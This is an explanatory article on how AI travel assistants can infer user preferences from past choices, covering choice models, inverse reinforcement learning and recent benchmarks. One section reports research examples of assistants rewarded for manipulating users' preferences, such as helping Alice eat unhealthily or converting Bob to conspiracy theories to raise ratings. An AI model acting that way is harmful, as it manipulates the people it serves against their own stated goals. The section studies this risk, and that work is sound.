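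The survey also shows why the difference matters in new situations. Suppose a direct route through a certain square earns a reward of 10 and a detour earns 9, but people always take the detour. Either a ban on the square or a penalty of 1.5, which reduces the direct route's reward to 8.5, would explain this. If the detour later earns only 8, a robot that learned the penalty goes through the square, while one that learned the ban stays out. Similarly, an assistant that learned a dislike worth $150 would choose the disliked option for a $200 discount. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that a reward that treats the limit as a penalty may fail when the surroundings or the limits change.

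Recent work tries to learn more from safe behaviour. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) addresses the problem that ordinary demonstrations may reveal little about the limits. Its method chooses new starting points and goals, and asks for demonstrations that will reduce its uncertainty. Looking for a $200 offer serves the same purpose. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, again assume known rewards. Their method balances caution against pursuing high rewards through steps that may be unsafe. An assistant that can ask the user has less need to strike this balance by itself.

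### Dropping a condition when nothing fits

Sometimes no option meets all of the user's conditions, and the assistant has to decide which to relax. The user's past choices may not help, since the user has never faced this combination, but the way they talk about each condition might.

*AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tested whether language models can infer this from a conversation. The study used 122 requests that no car in the catalogue could satisfy. Each request had a fixed part, such as the make and the type of gearbox, and two or four further conditions, such as a maximum price. Each simulated user had a hidden weight for each further condition, and GPT-5 wrote a short description of the user that reflected those weights. The assistant had to ask about the conditions, drop the least important, and recommend the best car that remained.

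The most successful method at finding the right car, local weighting, asks about one condition at a time and scores its importance from the wording of the answer. Global weighting scores all the conditions together after the conversation. Kurmaz trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, for the task and tested it on about 25 requests:

| Method | Dropped the right condition | Recommended the right car |
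|---|---|---|
| Local weighting, before training | 44% | 36% |
| Local weighting, after training | 52% | 48% |
| Global weighting, before training | 40% | 28% |
| Global weighting, after training | 56% | 36% |

At best, the methods therefore agreed with the user's preferences on 48% of requests, or about 12 of 25. Dropping a condition at random would be right about a third of the time. With so few requests, the differences between the methods could easily be due to chance. Larger models would probably do better.

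Finding a car to recommend was much easier than finding the right one. In the hardest version, only one of the four conditions would, if dropped, make any car available. A method based on formal checks, also using Qwen3-8B, recommended a car every time, but it was the right one only 5% of the time. Local weighting was right 44% of the time but failed to find any car for 34% of requests.

The task assumes that the user would give up any of the further conditions if necessary, and the assistant knows in advance that the make and gearbox are fixed. In ReSHAPE, by contrast, a hard limit looks like any other preference. If every condition is a hard limit, an assistant that always drops the least important condition will break one. A traveller who must stay in a meeting until 15:00 and be home by 18:00 may have no suitable flight, and needs to know that before the assistant buys a ticket.

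### Limits that have never affected a choice

In a simulation, Scobee and Sastry's method missed one of the limits they had built in, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so hardly anyone would have moved that way even without the ban, and the demonstrations looked the same with or without it.

Past trips reveal little about many of a traveller's limits. Suppose the late flight has cost $100 more than the early one on all five trips. A user with the same coefficient per dollar who doesn't mind arriving late would take the early flight all five times with probability 0.97. If no late flight was offered, the record is equally probable with or without a limit, so no choice model can learn anything about the limit from it, however many trips it contains.

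The limit may also be new. A user may have taken cheap late flights all summer but be unable to take them once their child starts school in September and they have to do the school run. A model fitted to the summer trips would still recommend a late flight. The assistant has to learn about the school run from the user or from a source such as a letter in their mailbox.

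## What else a choice reflects: mistakes, habits and the assistant itself

A user who never books the late flight may have a child to collect, or may never scroll down that far. Learning from choices always involves inferring what users want from what they chose, and mistakes, overlooked fees, habits and an employer's rules can all make that inference wrong. Once an assistant decides which flights the user sees, its earlier guesses about what the user wants also affect what the user picks.

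### One formula with two meanings

Computer scientists who infer people's goals from their behaviour use the same formula as economists. Their field, inverse reinforcement learning, began with a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The robots that learned limits from people's paths used its methods. Researchers usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often, but not always. This assumption leads to the logit (Rawat and Rust, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Computer scientists call the logit's scale the rationality parameter. When it is zero, people choose at random, and as it rises they come closer to always choosing the best option (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024).

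The two fields interpret the randomness differently. In the first example, the traveller chose flight A with probability 0.45, although B was better by $10 on price and time. An economist assumes that the traveller had a reason the analyst couldn't see, such as legroom. A computer scientist may treat it as a mistake. Both explanations fit the same pattern of bookings, but they have different implications for an assistant that always buys B. If the traveller had good reasons, the assistant leaves them about $30 a trip worse off, on average, than if they had chosen for themselves. If they were making mistakes, it leaves them $4.50 a trip better off.

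Some choices that look like mistakes make sense as part of a longer plan. In 1987, John Rust extended McFadden's model to sequences of decisions. In a dynamic choice model, the value of an option includes what it leads to:

Q = r + δV

Here r is the immediate reward, V is the value of the situation that follows, and δ (delta) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Q replaces βx in the logit formula. If δ is zero, the future doesn't matter and the model reduces to McFadden's logit, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes.

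Suppose flight A earns airline points that are worth $40 to the traveller today. The points make flight A better by $30, so the traveller usually takes it. An analyst who leaves out the points sees someone who usually refuses to pay $80 to save three hours, and concludes that the traveller values an hour at less than $27.

The traveller might also just like the airline, which would produce the same bookings. Rawat and Rust show that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour but predict different behaviour when the environment changes. One remedy is to observe the person in two environments that work differently enough. If the airline abolishes its points and the traveller switches to flight B, the points were probably the reason.

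### The traveller who always books the first flight

Watching people in more environments does not help if they may also be choosing badly. Suppose a traveller always books the first flight on the list, as some small language models did with hotels. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split such behaviour into two parts. The reward function represents what the person wants, and the planner, which includes all the person's biases, turns those wants into actions. Any reward function can explain any behaviour, because there is always a planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour.

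| What the traveller wants | How they choose | What the assistant should book |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap, fast flight | They don't look past the first one | The best flight on the whole list |
| Nothing in particular | They book the first one automatically | Any flight |
| To book whichever flight is first | They do exactly what they want | The first flight |
| To avoid whichever flight is first | They do the opposite of what they want | Any other flight |

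All four explanations predict the same bookings. More data cannot distinguish between them, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies even to an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out ones most people would dismiss, such as the idea that the traveller is trying to avoid the first flight. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than one for the behaviour alone, which here is "book the first flight". The odd explanations add only a line or two to that program, while the sensible one needs far more detail, such as how the traveller weighs price against time and how much effort they will put into looking.

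Simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation from its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and always acts against their own wishes. In a logit, multiplying both the scale and the tastes by −1 leaves every probability unchanged, because the minus signs cancel. A traveller who likes cheap, fast flights becomes one who likes slow, expensive flights but tends to choose what they like least. Analysts rule out the second explanation by assuming that the scale is positive, but they can't confirm that assumption from bookings.

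The argument about simplicity is less secure than the proof that any reward function fits. It requires a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments that sensible explanations are complex. One is that people's biases take a lot of detail to describe. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, but by different amounts for chocolate and for wine.

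Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that learning from behaviour is hopeless. People often agree about what somebody else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One such assumption is that the scale in the logit is positive. Methods that make such assumptions can be useful in practice. For example, Rawat and Rust report that researchers estimated route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

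### When the assumption about mistakes is wrong

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the assumption of noisy rationality tolerates many errors in the model of how people choose, while the assumption of perfect choice tolerates none. But noisy rationality works poorly as an assumption when people make systematic mistakes. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming it did far more damage than the irrationality itself. One simulated person could see only a few steps ahead and walked to a nearby reward, unaware of a more distant one. A program that assumed noisy rationality inferred that the nearby reward could not be much worse than the distant one. An assistant could make the same error about a traveller who never looks past the first flight.

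An alternative is to model how people make mistakes. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, assume that people are unsure how good each option is but can usually tell which of two is cheaper or faster. This offers another explanation of the attraction effect, in which adding the inferior flight C draws people to B. Seeing that B is both cheaper and faster than C gives people some evidence that B is good, so they choose it more often even though their tastes have not changed.

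The model predicted people's choices of hotels, cars, rental properties and voting districts better than the logit did. For cars, a model in which tastes shift with the list did even better. The assistant should act differently depending on which explanation is right. If flight C changed the user's tastes, B may now be the better ticket for them. If it only misled them about how good B is, the assistant should ignore its effect.

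### Changing only the order

A simpler test for the traveller who always books the first flight is to show the same flights in a different order. The travel site Expedia did this with hotels, listing them in random order for some users. *The Power of Rankings* found that a hotel's position affected whether people looked at it, but not whether they booked it after looking. This suggests that most people simply saw the first hotel sooner and had no desire to book it just because it was first.

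Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, explain what people's choices under different defaults can reveal about their preferences. Suppose 40% of a website's customers share their data when they have to opt in, and 65% share it when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck assume that a default can draw people towards the default option but never away from it, and that people who would choose the same option under either default prefer that option.

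When not sharing is the default, the 40% of customers who opt in are acting against it, so they want to share their data. Likewise, the 35% who opt out when sharing is the default want privacy. Among these 75% of customers, 53% (40/75) prefer to share. The other 25% accept whatever the default is, so we can't infer their preference from their choices. The proportion of all customers who want to share their data could be anywhere from 40% to 65%.

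The traveller who always books the first flight is like the remaining 25%. If they still book the first flight after the list is reordered, the assistant can tell that they aren't comparing flights, but not which one they would prefer. It could borrow an estimate from people who do compare, but the two groups may differ. In data on company pension plans, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to prefer joining the plan. Their method also needs normative assumptions, such as that the traveller doesn't care about the order of the list, which no booking can prove.

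An assistant can also trust some choices more than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes this for training language models on people's comparisons of the models' answers, by lowering the rationality parameter for choices that a bias is likely to have affected. In the earlier example, a purchase of flight B raised the probability that the user values an hour at $60, rather than $15, from 0.50 to 0.73. If the user was in a rush and the assistant halves the parameter for that purchase, the probability rises only to 0.64.

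### Fees the traveller does not notice

Suppose flight A charges $40 for a bag and flight B includes one. The traveller always brings a bag, so B really costs $40 more than A instead of $80. As before, they value an hour at $30 and have a price coefficient of −0.02, which the analyst knows from other choices. The estimated value of time depends on whether the traveller noticed the fee and whether the analyst included it:

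| Traveller | Analyst | Probability of choosing B | Estimated value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooks the fee | Leaves it out | 0.55 | $30 |
| Overlooks the fee | Includes it | 0.55 | $17 |
| Counts the fee | Leaves it out | 0.73 | $43 |
| Counts the fee | Includes it | 0.73 | $30 |

More complete data can make the estimate worse. If the traveller overlooks the fee but the analyst includes it, the traveller seems reluctant to pay even $40 to save three hours. An assistant that used the resulting estimate of $17 an hour would wrongly buy the slow flight on a route where neither airline charges for bags. The assistant should therefore estimate the value of time from the prices the traveller had in mind, but use the full price when it buys a ticket, because the traveller will have to pay the fee whether or not they noticed it.

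There is some evidence that people ignore costs like this. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2012), in *Inferring attribute non-attendance from stated choice data*, analysed the choices of 223 drivers in Sydney, who each answered 16 questions about hypothetical routes. The routes differed in time in flowing traffic, time in slow traffic, running costs and tolls. Using a model that allowed for drivers ignoring some of these, they estimated that 20% considered all four, 27% ignored just the running costs, and 20% considered only the toll.

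The estimated value of time was $13.18 an hour assuming that everyone considered every attribute. It rose to $17.96 after allowing for ignored attributes and leaving out drivers who did not trade time against money at all. The bias can also go the other way. Hensher asked car commuters in Sydney what they had ignored, and found that assuming full attention overstated their willingness to pay.

It is hard to tell from choices whether someone ignores an attribute or just cares little about it. *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* argues that models like the one for the Sydney drivers fail to distinguish the two. *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia* (Arora, Quaife and colleagues, 2022) also concludes that the usual models overestimate how often people ignore attributes. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) used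 a more flexible model of tastes and found that waiting time was the only attribute travellers ignored, and that only about 23% of them ignored it.

An assistant can test whether a user has overlooked the bag fee by mentioning it before the user chooses. If the user then switches flights, they had probably overlooked it.

### Habits and other people's rules

A user who has booked flight B ten times may have compared it with A only once. If the assistant treats these as ten separate decisions, its probability that the user values an hour at $60 rises from 0.50 to more than 0.999. If the user decided once and then repeated the booking, that probability should rise only to 0.73. If the route were cancelled and the user had to choose again, the assistant would learn more from that choice than from another year of the same booking.

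An employer's rules can mislead an assistant even more. Suppose a company refuses to pay more than $250 for a flight, which rules out B at $260. An employee who values an hour at $60 books flight A three times. An assistant that hasn't been given the rule would assign a probability of more than 99% to the employee valuing an hour at $15. If it had been given the rule, the bookings would not change its estimate, because the employee had no choice. Employers can also make the estimate too high, as with Lyft's business customers.

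The mistake in this example is to assume that the employee could have chosen B. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) illustrates this mistake with a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

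In simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that wrong assumptions about the available options often made no difference to what the robot did. In the worst cases, however, the person's choice looked like strong evidence for the opposite of what they wanted. A robot can easily detect the error only if the person picks something the robot thought was unavailable, and the employee who books flight A does not do this.

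### When the assistant draws up the list

An assistant knows which flights it has shown the user, so it should be able to avoid this error. But its choice of flights creates another problem. Suppose a new user values an hour at $60 but happens to book flight A on their first trip, perhaps because the airport was closer. The assistant's probability that they value an hour at $60 falls from 0.50 to 0.15, and the expected value of an hour falls to about $22. The assistant estimates that saving three hours is worth $65. B costs $80 more, so the assistant leaves it out and shows only seven-hour flights, and the user picks one.

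| Further trips booked from this shortlist | Probability of $60 if the assistant assumes the user rejected B | Probability of $60 if it records what it showed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.15 |

If the assistant treats each booking as a rejection of B, it becomes increasingly certain of something false. Recording which flights it showed prevents this, but the estimate stays at 0.15 because every flight on the list takes seven hours. To correct the estimate, the assistant has to list a faster flight occasionally, even though it expects the user to refuse it. If the user takes flight B once, the probability rises to 0.32 and the expected value of an hour to about $29, which makes B the assistant's best guess on the next trip.

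The order of the list also affects what people click on. Greminger (2022), in *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives*, used 51,510 of the Expedia searches with hotels in random order. The average list had 26 hotels, and people clicked on each about 4% of the time. Moving a hotel up one place raised its click rate by 0.14 percentage points on average, so moving it up ten places added about 1.4 points, or a third of the average rate. A recommender system that ranked hotels by clicks would therefore reinforce its own rankings, since hotels near the top would get more clicks and look more popular than they are.

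This feedback doesn't have to hurt users if the ranking is good to begin with. Greminger found that cheaper hotels and hotels that people generally liked gained the most from a higher position. In simulations, even a ranking designed to maximize Expedia's revenue left consumers better off than the company's own ranking. Correcting for position is not always simple, though. *Mere Position Effect in Booking Hotels Online* (Ert and Fleischer, 2016) describes an experiment in which people chose hotels at the top and bottom of the list more often than those in the middle. An assistant that shows three flights can avoid the problem by shuffling them.

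### When the assistant books by itself

If the assistant preselects a flight and asks the user to confirm, that flight becomes the default. As with data sharing, a user who overrides the default reveals a preference, but one who accepts it may not have looked at the alternatives.

An assistant that books without asking learns even less, because it finds out only whether the user complains. Suppose the user is equally likely to value an hour at $15 or at $60, and the assistant books flight A. Suppose 20% of users who would have preferred B complain, compared with 2% of the rest.

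| What happens | Probability that the user values an hour at $60 |
|---|---|
| The assistant books A and the user says nothing | 0.45 |
| The assistant books A and the user complains | 0.91 |
| The user chooses A over B | 0.15 |

Eight or nine trips without a complaint provide as much evidence as one real choice. Even that is optimistic, because some people never complain, and their silence provides no evidence, however long it lasts. An assistant that treated every uncontested booking as the user's choice would soon be very confident in whatever it first guessed.

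### Changing the preferences it serves

If people form preferences by comparing options, an assistant that selects the options also influences the preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that training an assistant to satisfy its users can reward it for changing what they want. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. But the assistant has learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well, so it helps her eat badly and she ends up content.

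The incentive also arises when a recommender system can change what a user likes. Suppose it shows Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one and rates it −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. His ratings add up to zero after two rounds and +100 after three, while the total stays at zero if the system leaves him alone. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings over three or more rounds will therefore convert him.

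Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this. But if Bob had started as a believer, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories even after he changed his mind. Planning only one step ahead removes some incentives but creates others, such as an incentive to show clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later. This is one reason YouTube explored planning further ahead.

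Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either allows harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the cautious objectives permits only behaviour that the user would like at least as much as having no assistant, under any preferences they might come to have. In Bob's case, the assistant could meet that condition only by doing nothing.

These examples are invented and do not show how much real assistants change people's preferences. A travel assistant probably has less influence than a news feed, but it could have the same incentive if its developers trained it on the ratings users give after each trip. Convincing a user that a seven-hour flight is a good chance to catch up on films could raise the rating as much as finding a faster flight.

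## How assistants do when users hold something back

Since 2025, researchers have built several tests in which an AI assistant has to find out something the user did not say. In most of them, a second language model plays the user. The missing information is usually a hard limit or a circumstance, and few tests require the assistant to work out how a user weighs one thing against another.

### Preferences that work like hard limits

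*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests assistants on planning trips that combine flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. It includes 82 preferences and 902 indirect ways of expressing them. For example, a user who wants a direct flight mentions a tightly packed schedule. The assistant starts with only the basic facts of the trip and has 20 turns to ask questions, search for options and recommend one for each part of the trip. GPT-4o plays the user and reveals a preference when the assistant asks about the right subject or when the conversation has made no progress for several turns.

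The table shows six of the eleven models, all from mid-2025 or earlier.

| Model | Preferences uncovered by asking | Preferences uncovered in total | Recommendations that suited the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 27% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24% | 30% | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 26% | 34% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19% | 32% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13% | 23% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 14% | 8% |

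Picking at random from the search results would give a suitable option about a fifth of the time, so even GPT-4o was only about 15 percentage points better than guessing. Uncovering more of the user's preferences did not guarantee better recommendations. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered the most preferences but recommended suitable options less often than GPT-4o did.

The researchers also let the models recommend several options for each part of the trip, and counted only the best one. GPT-4o's success rate doubled to 73%, although it now uncovered only 15% of the preferences. Qian and colleagues attribute such gains mostly to guessing. A short list could still replace many questions if the user recognizes the right option, but the test assumes that the user always does.

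A suitable option has to satisfy all of the user's preferences. If a user prefers direct flights, a flight with one short stop counts as wrong even at half the price. The preferences therefore work like hard limits, and the options that meet them all are compared only on cost, so a choice model would have almost nothing to estimate.

*ACCORD* (2026), published in August, starts from the same trips and adds preferences that are flexible or that change during the conversation. It has 100 travel scenarios with about 11 preferences each, of four kinds:

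- Under hard underspecification, the user has a firm preference and reveals it only when the assistant asks.
- Under soft underspecification, the user could live without the preference, but admits this only when the assistant has trouble satisfying it.
- An unachievable preference is one that no option satisfies. The user might want an upgrade to business class for under $150, and agree to $200 only after learning that $150 is impossible.
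- A triggered preference does not exist until the assistant mentions something relevant, such as a flight that includes a meal. General questions cannot bring it out.

The researchers scored each preference from 0 to 1. These are the averages on completed travel tasks, for models released in 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Hard | Soft | Unachievable | Triggered | Trips with every preference satisfied |
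|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 4% |

The scores for soft preferences are inflated because an option that fails one still earns between 0.3 and 0.7. If these partial scores average 0.5, Claude's 0.93 means that it satisfied about 86% of soft preferences, much the same as for firm ones. The results show more clearly that all five models had more trouble with preferences that the user adjusts or forms during the conversation.

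The researchers also prompted the models to decide at every step whether to raise an uncertainty with the user, but this did not improve the results. DeepSeek V3.2 asked so many questions that it ran out of turns, and completed 57% of the trips instead of all of them.

Soft preferences resemble the weights in a choice model. But for each booking the researchers included one option that satisfies everything, counting the fallbacks. An assistant that finds this option never has to decide which preference to sacrifice, or for how much money. The ReSHAPE trips test trade-offs more directly, because cheap meals can make up for a mediocre rating.

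### Circumstances the assistant can look up

An assistant can discover what a user left out without asking. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which the assistant operates a simulated iPhone. The assistant cannot ask the user anything, but it can check the phone's settings, files and apps.

In one scenario, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague, each wearing one of the colleague's AirPods. An assistant that takes the request literally would connect the AirPods and stop. But the phone sends different sound to each ear, and its balance is set far to the right, so one listener would hear much less. The user mentioned neither setting, but an assistant can find both with a single check.

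In a successful run, the assistant lists the nearby audio devices, pairs the colleague's AirPods and connects to them. It then reads the audio settings, switches on mono sound so that both earbuds play the same thing, and moves the balance to the centre. Switching to mono pauses the podcast, so the assistant has to start it again. Across 11 models, assistants switched on mono sound in 89% of attempts, but also centred the balance in only 11%.

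The best of these 2025 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios, where passing means meeting every requirement. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro passed 38.5%. Giving models more time to reason made little difference, and lowered GPT-5's score by 3.4 points. In successful runs, the models usually looked around before changing anything and checked afterwards that the change had worked.

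The pass rates do not measure how often assistants fail at ordinary requests. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and they rewrote many scenarios to make them harder. The pattern of failures is more informative than the 48.3% figure, because the necessary information was often available to the models.

Some of the scenarios hide a hard limit in the same way. In one, a user asks the assistant to archive old documents, some of which are labeled as awaiting legal review. The assistant never looked at the label in 68% of cases. Similarly, an assistant booking the flight home could find out about the school run by checking the user's calendar, but not from their past fares.

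### Rules that nobody mentioned

Sometimes the missing information isn't recorded anywhere the assistant can look. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tests what happens when a request omits its goal, context or constraints, or leaves them vague. It uses 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or reporting on access logs. Context includes facts such as which of several data sources to use. Constraints are rules about what the assistant may do, such as which files it must not open.

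Huang and colleagues ran five models, including GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context). For each run, they checked separately whether the model finished the job and whether it followed the rules of the original task.

| What the request lacks | Finished the job | Obeyed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
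| Clear goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Any goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Clear context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Key context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Clear constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Any constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

An assistant usually stops working if the user leaves out the goal, so the user at least notices that something is wrong. When the user leaves out a constraint instead, the assistant finishes the task as often as before but nearly always violates the constraint. A travel assistant that buys flight A fails in this second way, because the purchase goes through and the problem becomes apparent only when nobody is there for school pickup.

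The 0% partly reflects the study's design. Huang and colleagues judged the runs by rules that the request no longer contained, so the assistants had no way of knowing them. They could still have asked before opening a sensitive file. In three of the harnesses, the models asked a question in only 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with incomplete requests. In the fourth, they asked in 26.6%, so how often an assistant asks depends partly on the software around the model.

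Nobody answered these questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of every run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete request. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when a goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Since the systems succeed about three quarters of the time with complete requests, the smaller gain suggests that they asked questions in only about 4% of the runs with missing constraints. This was their lowest rate, even though asking was the only way to avoid the mistake in those runs.

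Users leave out similar things in real requests. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research assistant. They found 176 cases in which a later version of a question added information missing from the first. In 45% of cases the missing information was about scope, such as a time period or place. In 37% it was a technical term, and in 33% a preference about the answer. The sample is tiny and the researchers were not booking travel, but most of what they left out was not a matter of taste.

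Wen and colleagues then removed such details from questions in existing tests. The answers remained about as well supported by their citations, but they met fewer of the user's needs. The AI systems tended to fill the gaps with assumptions from their training and often did not ask, even when they recognized that something was missing.

### Travellers who want different things

When people plan a holiday together, each may keep some preferences private. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, May 2026) simulates this with 650 trips within China for groups of two to six people. The assistant talks to everyone in a group chat. The simulated travellers do not volunteer their preferences, and speak only when the assistant addresses them or when a plan violates something they feel strongly about.

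Each preference has one of four strengths: must, prefer, avoid or reject. The assistant has to judge the strength from how the traveller talks. More than three quarters of the trips contain at least one conflict, with an average of 7.5 per trip. When two travellers disagree, the assistant can ask one of them to compromise, or split the group for part of the trip, which lowers the assistant's score.

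In *GroupTravelBench*, a plan gains or loses two points for each strong preference it satisfies or violates, and one point for each weak one. This makes it the closest of these tests to a choice model with weights, but it also means that a "must" is not a hard limit. A plan that breaks one traveller's "must" but satisfies three of the same person's "prefer" items still gets a positive score (−2 + 3 = 1). That would be wrong for a parent who has to be home for the school run. *UserBench* has the opposite flaw, since it treats a liking for direct flights as a hard limit.

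DeepSeek V4 Pro uncovered 64% of the travellers' preferences, while none of the other eight models uncovered more than 31%. Its plans also had the highest average score, but the least satisfied member of a group scored on average about half as much as the most satisfied one. Only 8% of its plans passed all nine checks of whether the trip was physically possible, which cover areas such as transport, lodging and timing. Qwen3.5-Plus did best on these checks, with 12% of its plans passing all nine.

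A pleasant conversation was a poor predictor of the plan's quality. A language model grading the process gave GPT-5.1 the second-highest score, 85 out of 100, but only 1% of GPT-5.1's plans were valid.

### Few tests include past choices

These five tests show how well assistants do when they have to ask, look around or guess. None of them gives the assistant a record of the user's past choices, so poor results are not evidence against learning from choices.

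| Test | Published | What it mainly hides | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *UserBench* | July 2025 | Preferences that work like hard limits | Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| *Implicit Intelligence* | February 2026 | Circumstances, and some hard limits | GPT-5.2-pro, Gemini 3 Pro |
| *GroupTravelBench* | May 2026 | Weights, expressed in words | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Max |
| *ACCORD* | August 2026 | Hard limits, with some flexibility | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 |
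| *AM-Bench* | October 2026 | Goals, circumstances and hard limits | GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 |

All of these models are now behind the best available, some by more than a year. Newer models may well score higher, but their scores would still not show how well an assistant can estimate a value of time.

Tests that do use choices have other limitations. Qiu and colleagues' flight task includes only five choices per user. Kireyev fitted logit models to thousands of hotel bookings, but language models, not users, made the bookings. In CoShop, Saracay and colleagues gave assistants the user's past purchases and ratings, but nobody fitted a choice model to that data.

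Two recent tests put more emphasis on the user's history. *AdaptArena* (September 2026) has 480 web tasks that an assistant can complete correctly only by inferring a preference from past behaviour. *iPrefBench* (October 2026) tests assistants that operate a phone, and divides the missing details into two groups. The assistant can infer some from the history, because they reflect a stable habit or a fixed personal fact. It has to ask about the others, which depend on the present occasion. This resembles the difference between a traveller's lasting tastes and the circumstances of a particular trip.

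In both tests, each missing detail has a single right answer. An assistant that notices the user always books an aisle seat can fill in "aisle" without estimating how much the user values it. Choice models become useful when the aisle seat costs $60 more than usual or is available only on the slower flight.

A fairer test of choice models would give the assistant perhaps 20 past bookings, including the flights the user turned down, and then offer it new flights at unfamiliar prices. Some trips would fall on days with a school run in the user's calendar. A choice model should help the assistant weigh the prices, and the calendar should help it account for the school run. Comparing assistants that have a choice model, calendar access, both or neither would show how much each contributes.

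### How far simulated users resemble real ones

Simulated users cost little and can repeat the same conversation with every model, but an assistant that does well with them may have adapted to the way language models talk. Two studies compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a widely used test in which an AI customer service agent handles requests from airline passengers and shoppers.

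Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the same customers, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulated customers were more polite, complained less and gave more information at once. A person might say only that they need help with a return, while a simulated customer also gives an email address, order number and date.

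Zhou and colleagues combined several such comparisons into an index of how closely a simulator resembles people. The best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 93 when compared with one another. GPT-4o, which plays the user in *UserBench*, scored 71, and GPT-5.1, which plays the user in *ACCORD*, scored 73.5. Instructing a model to behave more like a person made some of its habits more realistic but lowered its overall score.

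Despite these results, scores on the travel tests may be too low rather than too high, because the tests instruct simulated users to hold information back. A real parent who sees a flight landing at 19:00 would probably object at once, while the simulated user in *ACCORD* reveals a firm preference only when asked directly.

An assistant's measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference of that size between two assistants could therefore come from the simulated user.

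The researchers also compared simulated users with real people on 18 shopping tasks. The agent succeeded with Americans 31% of the time on tasks where it always failed with simulated users, and 39% of the time on tasks where it succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time. Some of this gap is probably due to chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the results of just five simulated runs. But the simulation was also less accurate for some groups. Its average error was 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with whom the agent also succeeded less often.

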